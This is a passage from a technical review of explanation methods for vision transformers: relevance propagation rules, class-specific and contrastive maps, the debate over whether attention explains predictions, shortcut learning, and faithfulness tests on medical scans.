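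R_i = Σ_j W_ji x_i · R_j / (z_j + ε)

where R is relevance and ε is a small number that avoids division by zero. Suppose an output of 5 is the sum of contributions of 4 and 1. Its relevance then goes to the two inputs in the ratio 4 to 1.

Attention is harder because it multiplies weights by values that both depend on the picture. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules for these steps. A product of two such quantities splits its relevance equally between them. An elementwise nonlinearity passes its relevance on unchanged. For the softmax, which turns raw scores x_i into weights a_i, the rule is

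R_i(score) = x_i (R_i(weight) − a_i Σ_j R_j(weight))

For vision transformers, they also give positive weights extra influence in linear layers, which reduces visible noise.

The softmax rule does not preserve the total. Suppose the raw scores in the dog-and-cat picture are 1.39 for each animal and 0 for the sofa and the window, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Half of the dog score of 1.7 goes to the value vectors. The other half, 0.85, is split among the attention weights as 1.0, −0.2, 0.05 and 0. The rule turns these into about 0.91, −0.75, 0 and 0 for the raw scores. The new values sum to about 0.17 instead of 0.85.

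Achtibat and colleagues regard this loss of relevance as correct. A softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so a hidden constant should absorb the part of its output that isn't due to the scores. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to preserving the total relevance. It treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. In its comparison, this method kept 0.82 of the relevance, while the AttnLRP rule kept 0.29. However, the AttnLRP rule located objects better on a Base model.

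*Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the same distinction to classify relevance methods. Some follow only the values, while AttnLRP also follows the softmax and the product of queries and keys. Following only the values would give the signed contributions in the dog-and-cat example. But it can't explain why the model attended to the dog, and that attention is part of the reason the dog score is high.

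A correct total doesn't make a map faithful either, since spreading the dog score evenly over the four patches would also add up to 1.7. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing methods for transformers overlook the position embeddings, so they also lose any relevance that belongs to a patch's place in the grid.

### Why a class map can cover the whole object

A class-sensitive map may still cover an entire bird, as with the Blue Grosbeak, whose blue body raises its class score. CDAM and the other methods that multiply by attention also tend to keep the outline of the attention map, because they give patches with almost no attention a score near zero.

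Finer-CAM changes the question instead of the method of attribution. Zhang and colleagues compute Grad-CAM's channel weights for the target class c and a similar class d, then subtract:

α_k(c, d) = α_k(c) − γ α_k(d)

Suppose a classifier uses two channels, one for blue feathers on the body and one for brown feathers on the wing. The Grosbeak's weights for these channels are 3 and 2. The Grandala, an all-blue bird, has weights of 3 and 0. Ordinary Grad-CAM gives the Grosbeak's body 3 and its wing 2, so the body is brighter. Subtracting γ times the Grandala's weights, with γ at 0.6, changes these values to 1.2 and 2, which makes the wing brighter. With γ at 1, the body disappears from the map.

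The comparison needs only the classifier's response to the other class, not a picture of that class. Subtracting two finished maps doesn't give the same result, because their negative values have already been set to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that direct subtraction produced noisier maps.

The choice of comparison also changes which parts of the image are highlighted. For one yellow bird, the ordinary map highlighted the neck and chest. Comparisons with three other species, all partly yellow, highlighted the wing, the head and the back. To find out why the model chose this species, a user therefore has to specify an alternative or average over several.

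Finer-CAM also works with a DINOv2 backbone. On the CUB birds, masking the brightest 5% of pixels in its map lowered confidence in the target relative to the most similar class by 0.151, compared with 0.124 for Grad-CAM. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to Score-CAM, which masks the image instead of using gradients, the drop on the set of 525 bird species shrank from 0.042 to 0.036. Finer-CAM also helps little when no other class resembles the target.

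### When there is no linear head

Many people use DINO without training a head, for example by comparing a new image with stored ones. This setup has no class score to differentiate, but the similarity between the new image and a stored one can replace it.

Brocki and colleagues average the final class tokens of example images to get a vector l_c, which they call a concept. They then apply the CDAM formula to the dot product of l_c and a new image's class token. This is the same as using a linear head whose weight vector is l_c, so the points above about CDAM still apply.

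A map made from ten pictures of stripes covered a zebra's body but not a cheetah's. A map made from ten pictures of animal tails tended to highlight the cheetah's tail. The examples may share features the user didn't intend to include. For example, a concept made from 30 images of hammers also highlighted the wooden handles of screwdrivers. A concept made from zebra images highlighted part of an elephant's wrinkled trunk, which suggests that the network represents the wrinkles as something like stripes.

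Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, explain nearest-neighbour decisions. In each block, they keep the weighted value vectors a_j v_j separate instead of adding them up, which preserves location information. They then weight each dimension by its importance for the decision, sum the dimensions to get a map with one number per patch, and accumulate the maps from the first block to the last.

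With a linear head, each dimension's importance comes from the gradient of the class score. A label-trained model classified one picture labelled "hatchet" as a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, and the map for that answer covered the dog. When Liao and colleagues explained the "hatchet" score instead, the map moved to the hatchet.

For a nearest-neighbour decision, the importance of dimension d is proportional to the average of χ_d ν_d over the neighbours, where χ is the new picture's class token and ν is a neighbour's. The method sets negative importances to zero. This is a reasonable measure of how much a dimension adds to the similarity, but using it to weight patches can give a patch's contribution the wrong sign. If χ_d is −2 and ν_d is −1, the dimension raises the similarity, so a patch that contributed the −2 should get a higher score. The formula multiplies that −2 by a positive importance,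 which lowers the patch's score instead.

The nearest-neighbour version also applies the same importances in every block, although later layers transform what earlier blocks contributed. Liao and colleagues show example maps for DINO, but their tables compare the method with others only on label-trained models. A simpler option would be to use the nearest neighbours as the examples in CDAM's concept version, keeping only those labelled "cat" to see the evidence for "cat".

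HiLRP can also explain an output that involves no examples or classes. Nishankar and colleagues start from the cosine similarity between the class tokens of a picture and its mirror image, and trace it back to the pixels. The resulting map shows what makes the two tokens similar, which is close to what DINO's training rewards. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map could well include both animals.

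### A case for filtered attention

Some researchers think the attention map needs cleaning more than replacing. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue that explanations should be plausible to people as well as faithful to the model, and that attention can meet both requirements once the noise is removed.

The RFEM method performs rollout separately for each head, because averaging the heads first lets flat maps dilute sharp ones. In each head's result, it sets values that exceed the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations to 1 and all others to 0. It then adds up the resulting maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. The combined map is still the same for every class. A variant, RFEM-Class, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class before the rollout.

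The table shows some of the results on MexCulture, a set of photographs of Mexican buildings with recordings of where people looked. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, and deletion removes them.

| Method | Correlation with human gaze | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.848 | 0.345 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.867 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.489 | 0.878 | 0.282 |
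| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.552 | 0.315 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.820 | 0.414 |

Filtering improved rollout on all three measures, and adding the class improved it further. This is decent evidence that attention contains a useful signal that plain rollout obscures. RFEM-Class is also faster than AttnLRP, taking 0.03 seconds per image compared with 0.09.

The evidence for class sensitivity is much weaker. MexCulture images usually show one building, so a map can do well on them without responding to the class, as RFEM does. Ayyar and colleagues don't report a test that uses the map for the wrong class, and agreement with gaze can't substitute for that test.

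### What counts as a contribution

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The table gives three reasonable measures of how much each patch adds to the dog score of 1.7. The middle column applies the full CDAM formula, which also accounts for how the attention weights change with the tokens. That column uses the same raw attention scores as the AttnLRP example.

| Patch | Attention fixed | Full CDAM | Fall in score if the patch is removed |
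|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Cat | −0.4 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Sofa | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Window | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Removing the sofa raises the dog score slightly, although the sofa's contribution is positive. The softmax redistributes the sofa's attention to the other patches, which on average support "dog" more strongly. Removing the cat raises the score far more than its contribution of −0.4 suggests, because much of the attention it received moves to the dog. All the columns are correct, but only the last one shows what would happen without the cat.

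Full CDAM is also only a first-order approximation. It treats the class score as a straight line with the slope measured at the actual tokens, and its values add up to 2.0 instead of 1.7. Integrated CDAM reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at 50 points between blank tokens and the real ones. Brocki and colleagues recommend trying the basic version first because Integrated and Smooth CDAM require 50 times as many maps.

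A method can avoid gradients by running the model on parts of the picture. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues use the model's activations to choose up to 1,024 subsets of patches, each containing 98 of the picture's 196 patches. They run the model on every subset and give a patch a high score if the subsets that contain it produce a high class score. Because a transformer accepts any number of tokens, they can leave patches out instead of painting over them. The method takes the effects of all layers into account, but it requires up to 1,024 runs per picture.

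### How far back to go

Brocki and colleagues say that CDAM explains only the head and last block of the network. It can therefore highlight a patch because of information that earlier layers copied there from elsewhere, and it may miss most of the score in very large models, whose last layer changes the class token only slightly.

Going back to the pixels should solve this, but it tends to make the maps for different classes more alike. Chefer and colleagues observed that salient regions often blur the class-specific signal when a method propagates all the way to the input. Brocki and colleagues likewise suspect that Grad-CAM and CDAM are sensitive to the class because they stop at high-level features. This may be because all class scores depend on the backbone's early layers, so anything that strongly activates those layers appears in every map.

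Stopping early may make the maps only slightly worse in some models. When Chefer and colleagues used only the last attention layer in their method, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) rose from 17.0% to 18.0%, which was still better than rollout through all the layers. This was a Base model trained with labels, so the loss in quality could be greater for large self-supervised models.

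### Rankings depend on the test

AttnLRP's ranking depends on the test and the dataset. On MexCulture, it has by far the worst insertion score in the table above. Ayyar and colleagues also used a version of the fidelity test, which removes pixels in both orders. On that test, AttnLRP scored 0.90 on MexCulture and RFEM-Class scored 0.92, a negligible difference given how much the scores varied between images. On ImageNet photographs, AttnLRP came first, with 8.69 against 8.33.

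Some of these differences come from the filling that replaces the removed pixels. Englebert and colleagues warn that a replacement can accidentally resemble another class. Because class probabilities must add up to one, this lowers the target's probability even if the removed pixels didn't matter. They therefore repeat their tests with blurred, random, black and average-coloured replacements.

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other attribution methods on ten architectures, and none of the earlier methods was reliable on every family of vision transformers. A common faithfulness score, which correlates importance with the effect of masking, was indistinguishable from noise because masking barely changed the models' predictions. On one measure of location, a blob placed in the middle of every picture, regardless of its content, outscored most real methods when the objects were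 large and central.

They propose judging maps by whether the relevance adds up to the score and by how well the maps agree with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a region over many different orders. The first criterion favours HiLRP, whose rules are designed to preserve the total. The Shapley comparison is a useful independent check, but it requires choosing what replaces the missing regions. Neither criterion tests whether the map for "dog" would explain "cat" equally well, so comparing class-specific methods still requires the wrong-class test.

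## Whether an attention map shows how a classifier reasons

When people use an attention map to explain a classifier, they rely on an argument that they seldom spell out. For a photograph that the classifier has labelled "dog", it has three premises:

1. The model attends to the dog.
2. The classifier uses what the model attends to.
3. What the classifier uses is its reason for answering "dog".

The first premise is true of tokens but not necessarily of regions of the image, because earlier layers can mix information from the rest of the picture into the dog's tokens. The second premise leaves out the value vectors, which can make a token with a large weight contribute almost nothing. The third can fail because a patch may count against the answer, as the cat did in the photograph of the dog and the cat.

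Some researchers also use the argument in reverse. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) presents a modified transformer whose maps concentrate more on objects. It also shows a standard model that classified a cat correctly without attending to it, and concludes from many such maps that standard models often rely on shortcuts and background features. They may, but the maps can't establish this, because a bright patch of wall could be what Ma and colleagues call a "rogue token" and contain information about the cat.

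### The dispute over text models

The best-known dispute about the second premise concerned text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors with learned weights, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

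They began by ranking the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much removing the word changed the prediction. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews, but only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. Both correlations rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. The researchers suspect that the recurrent network causes the disagreement, because it can mix all the words into each vector, while the heat map shows the weights over the original words.

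They then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when the original attention had concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model's attention emphasised the word "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. For hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such records are almost conclusive.

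Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched separately for each text, which makes alternatives easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

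They proposed four tests. In one, they trained the models with equal weights on all words. For the newsgroup posts, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.942 to 0.934. Shuffling the attention weights has little effect on a model that barely depends on them, so they dropped this dataset. They also retrained the models from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between training runs. It was stable for one dataset of film-review sentences, but varied a lot for the records of patients without diabetes.

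In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether a different model could use the attention weights. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using fixed weights. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original model's attention weights. The trained attention evidently contains some information about which words matter.

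For the last test, they trained a single adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while attending to different words. On film reviews, one adversary's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a real model can produce alternative attention, although this was harder to obtain than Jain and Wallace's experiment suggested. It was also less useful to the simple network, which scored only 0.700 with the attention of a more extreme adversary.

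Later work suggests that the answer depends on the task and the model. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the adversaries did not learn different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tested ways to keep each word's vector closer to the word itself. Shuffling attention lowered the newsgroup score by 14.1 points in the ordinary model and by 66.0 points in a model with an additional word-prediction objective. The newsgroup result supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing, although the benefit was much less consistent for film-review sentences.

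### What carries over to images

The problem of mixing also applies directly to vision transformers. The text models had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, while a Base vision transformer mixes its patches in eleven layers before the layer whose attention map people usually display.

We can prove that alternative attention weights also exist for images. A head in the last layer of a Base model combines 197 value vectors, each of length 64. To keep the head's output the same, the new weights must satisfy 65 equations, one for each component of the output and one that makes the weights sum to 1. With 197 weights, this leaves at least 132 independent directions in which the map can change without changing any class score. But the weights must also stay positive, which may limit these changes to small ones, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a very different map exists.

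Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is weaker for a frozen backbone. They argued that attention and the output layer belong together because the model learned both for the same task. This applies to a fine-tuned vision transformer. But when a linear head is added to frozen DINO, the attention has already been trained to make the outputs for different crops of an image agree. The classifier's output still depends on that attention, but the attention was never adapted to the classes.

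The text experiments also provide little evidence about class sensitivity. Most of the classification tasks had two classes, so a single map could reasonably cover the evidence for both, as with the lung nodules. A map for a classifier with 1,000 classes needs to show which class a patch supports.

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) includes a rough equivalent of the test with equal weights. Its classifier doesn't use DINOv2's class token. Instead, it passes each patch token through a small trained network, averages the results with equal weights and assigns five features to each class. It reached 88.3% accuracy on the CUB bird dataset, compared with 87.9% for a linear head on the class token, so good accuracy doesn't require the class token's final attention weights. But this test is less controlled than the one for text, because the two classifiers differ in other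 ways, and a version without the sparse assignment of features reached only 78.1%.

Ayyar and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter to support their case for plausibility, which is a reasonable goal for communicating with people. But people expect an explanation of an animal classifier to highlight the animal, and any map that highlights foreground objects will meet that expectation, whatever the classifier does.

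### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels. In most of the training photographs, cows are in green pastures and camels are in deserts. The classifier learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, and makes few training errors. If such a classifier is a linear head on a frozen DINO backbone, its attention map can still outline the animal.

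*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the story into a numerical problem. The background features are 100 times as strong as the animal features, and the background matches the animal in 95% to 99% of the examples. We can use the same ratio in the simplified last layer. Let the score be f_cow − f_camel, so a positive total means "cow". Suppose a cow's own appearance contributes 0.05 per unit of attention, grass 5 and sand −5.

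In one version of the case, the background information stays in the background patches, and the cow receives 80% of the attention. In another, the cow receives all the attention, but earlier layers have copied some of the background information into the cow's tokens, which adds 4 to their response on grass and subtracts 4 on sand.

| Photograph | Attention on the cow | From the cow's patches | From the background patches | Total | Answer |
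|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, separate tokens | 80% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | cow |
| Cow on sand, separate tokens | 80% | 0.04 | −1.00 | −0.96 | camel |
| Cow on grass, mixed tokens | 100% | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 | cow |
| Cow on sand, mixed tokens | 100% | −3.95 | 0 | −3.95 | camel |

In all four cases the map is bright on the cow, but the background determines the classifier's answer. With separate tokens, the cow would need more than 99% of the attention to outweigh the sand. The map's neat outlines were there before the head was trained, and they would be the same for a head that did recognise animals. A developer who tests the classifier on photographs from the same source as the training data will see these outlines along with high accuracy, and may wrongly conclude that it recognises animals.

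The two versions need different tests. With separate tokens, a class-specific attribution in the last layer reveals the problem, because it assigns 1.00 of the total 1.04 to the grass. With mixed tokens, the same attribution assigns everything to the cow and is as misleading as the attention map, so the developer would have to trace the score back through the earlier layers, or replace the grass with sand and run the classifier again.

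It is unclear how much background information DINO's object tokens contain. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the average of all patch tokens, as an indication of how much the patches share the global summary. The similarity was 43.9% for a Base DINOv2 model, 2.2% for a Large DINOv2 model and 8.9% for a Base model of the original DINO. Object tokens therefore seem more likely to contain background information in the Base DINOv2 model than in the original DINO. The measure is crude, though, because patches can carry background information without resembling the class token.

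The same study shows that a map can easily look right without being part of the decision. Zimmermann and colleagues built a version of their classifier that uses only the class token, then applied the same small network to the patch tokens to draw a map. On average, 99.2% of the map's activation fell on or just around the bird. They caution that this figure means less than the 95.0% for their main classifier, because the class-token version doesn't compute its answer from the patches in the map.

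### Shortcuts in real classifiers

The numbers for the cow and the camel are invented. A DINO class token contains plenty of information about animals, so a linear head doesn't have to use the background. Experiments can test whether it does, and many use Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The background usually matches the bird in training, so researchers report accuracy for the worst group, typically one of the two where bird and background conflict.

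*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) trained classifier heads on four frozen backbones, including DINOv2. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.84 across the settings tested. Methods designed to resist misleading correlations averaged between 0.63 and 0.95. All of them changed only the head, so the attention maps of the three transformer backbones stayed the same and can't show whether a head relies on a misleading correlation.

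*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also changes what happens after the backbone. Whitening removes correlations between features and gives them all the same variance, so a strong background feature no longer has an advantage over a weak animal feature. Whitening significantly raised worst-group accuracy on two image benchmarks, but not on a text benchmark. This suggests that ordinary linear heads rely on misleading features partly because those features are strong, as in the cow-and-camel problem.

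A backbone whose attention outlines objects well can also, evidently, do poorly when backgrounds are misleading. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on one image per class and tested them on photographs with different backgrounds. On Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds, the best result was 80.8% with DINOv2 and 33.0% with MoCo-v3, although Walmer and colleagues had found that MoCo-v3's best heads outline objects about as well as DINO's. The comparison doesn't include results for ordinary backgrounds, so some of the gap may come from weaker features.

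Editing the image gives more direct evidence. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) filled in either the background or the foreground of 1,000 Waterbirds test images with the average colour, without changing the trained model. With only the background visible, the model was 90.6% and 97.3% accurate on the two groups where the background matches the bird, but 30.3% and 34.5% accurate on the other two. With only the foreground visible, average accuracy barely changed, from 84.7% to 84.1%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The background had been causing errors on images where it didn't match the bird, but average accuracy didn't reveal this. The foreground masks came from the model's own pipeline, so they may have missed parts of some birds.

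*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) estimates a patch's influence by discarding its token. The paper also tries attention maps as a substitute that requires less computation, but advises treating them as qualitative visualisations.

The shortcut can also be in the backbone. A "Clever Hans effect" occurs when a model makes the right prediction for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared explanations with pixel-level annotations and found the effect, at least in some cases, in every model it tested. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which used methods based on relevance propagation, reports that the effect is widespread in unsupervised models and warns that many later applications depend on them. If a backbone has learned to represent a copyright mark instead of the animal beside it,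 a better head may not be able to recover the information about the animal.

### Maps of medical scans

A misleading map matters more when a doctor may rely on it. In *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification*, Liu, Georgescu and colleagues (2025) adapted DINO and other image models to 3D scans. Their classifier processes a scan slice by slice, using a frozen backbone with small trained additions, and weights each slice using a learned query. To draw a 3D heat map, they multiply each slice's last-layer attention map by the slice's weight.

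The maps highlighted injuries to the liver, spleen, bowel and kidney. In a patient with pancreatic cancer, the map highlighted a widened pancreatic duct, an important sign when the tumour is hard to see. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adapted models learn clinically relevant features. The classifier detects this cancer well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.962, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had cropped the scans to the pancreas or the injured organ beforehand, so the maps had fewer irrelevant areas to highlight. They also don't report whether the map highlights the duct in healthy patients. Brocki and colleagues' lung-nodule model attended to both benign and malignant nodules.

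For the pancreatic scan, Liu and colleagues compared the raw attention map with three others. All four highlighted the widened duct, but attention rollout was noisier, with activity spread over more of the scan. Weighting the attention by its gradient for the predicted class made the maps more focused, especially when they did this only in the last layer. The comparison was purely visual, so it doesn't show which map best reflects the classifier. It also can't reveal that the raw attention map is the same for every class. Liu and colleagues trained another model to score 18 chest abnormalities at once, and their formula would give it the same heat map for all 18, from emphysema to fluid around the lungs.

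In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how a classifier's confidence changes when image patches are removed or added, which the visual comparison does not show. They used MRI scans of single breasts with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their classifier combines slices processed by a DINOv3 backbone. They ran these deletion and insertion tests on 116 scans. To remove a patch, they stopped the transformer from attending to it.

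To test how much the gradient-based methods benefit from class information, they also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, so that the result, like attention, did not depend on the class.

| Map | Removing patches (lower is better) | Restoring patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
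| Gradient attention rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient attention rollout, average over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, average over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Attention did clearly better than a random order, so it tends to fall on patches that matter to this model. The best class-specific maps did better still, but lost their advantage when averaged over classes. Attention therefore seems to fall short here largely because it lacks information about the class. However, Poolpol and colleagues also switched from positive to absolute gradients for the averaged maps, which could account for some of the loss.

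The results depended considerably on how they removed patches. When they painted the patches black, the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. They suspect that the black patches made the scans so unnatural that confidence fell regardless of which patches were missing. Someone who used only this test could have concluded that none of the maps was much better than chance.

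The appearance of the maps was a poor guide to their scores. For a malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although their scores over the whole test set differed a lot. On a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient rollout looked different despite their similar scores. The classifier was only 57% accurate and the study covers a single task, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. But doctors would want to understand a weak classifier's mistakes, and a map that highlights the lesion whether the classifier is right or wrong would not help them.

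### Choosing where to look

Some tasks need a map that doesn't depend on the class. Examples are finding objects in unlabelled photographs, where no class is given, and choosing which part of a picture to examine before identifying what it shows.

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* tests the second use. Saccades are the quick eye movements that point our sharpest vision at one place after another. The program runs DINO on the full picture, takes the highest attention across heads at each patch, and reveals a small square around the patch with the highest value. It then suppresses that area in the map and moves on to the next peak, up to ten times. After each step, a classifier on the same backbone classifies the picture from the revealed patches alone.

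Accuracy rose much faster with squares chosen by attention than with random ones, even though the chosen squares overlapped more and so revealed less of the picture. The classifier recovered most of its usual accuracy with less than half the pixels. It sometimes failed even when a square contained the whole object, possibly because it also needed the surroundings.

The researchers also tested a different network, a ResNet-50, on a single square covering 2.1% of the picture. It was more accurate with squares chosen using DINO's attention than with squares from the centre or from two programs that predict where people look. One of those programs predicts human gaze better than DINO does, so resembling human gaze can't be the whole reason for DINO's advantage. DINO's training on ImageNet, the source of the test pictures, may have helped.

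This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simple network. In both cases, a second model benefits from the first model's attention, so the attention contains useful information about the input, but neither result shows why the first model gave a particular answer. In its current form, the method saves no computation, because DINO has to process the full picture first. Maps from smaller versions of the pictures worked almost as well and would take less computation.

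### Which claims need more evidence

Suppose a classifier on a frozen DINO backbone labels a photograph of a cow on a beach "cow", and the attention map outlines the cow. The table lists claims someone might make about this result and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The class token gives most of its last-layer attention to tokens at the cow's position. | The attention map |
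| The backbone tends to pick out animals from their surroundings. | Attention maps for many photographs, compared with outlines of the animals |
| The tokens at the cow's position raise the "cow" score. | A class-specific attribution |
| They support "cow" more than "camel". | An attribution for the difference between the two scores |
| The cow's appearance matters more to the answer than the sand does. | New class scores after changing the cow and the sand separately |
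| The classifier doesn't depend on backgrounds in general. | Accuracy on many animals in unusual places, or with their backgrounds replaced |

If the cow's tokens contain information about the sand, an attribution that stops at the last layer can't establish the claim about the cow's appearance. Edits to the photograph should look natural, so replacing the sand with a real pasture is a better test than painting it black.
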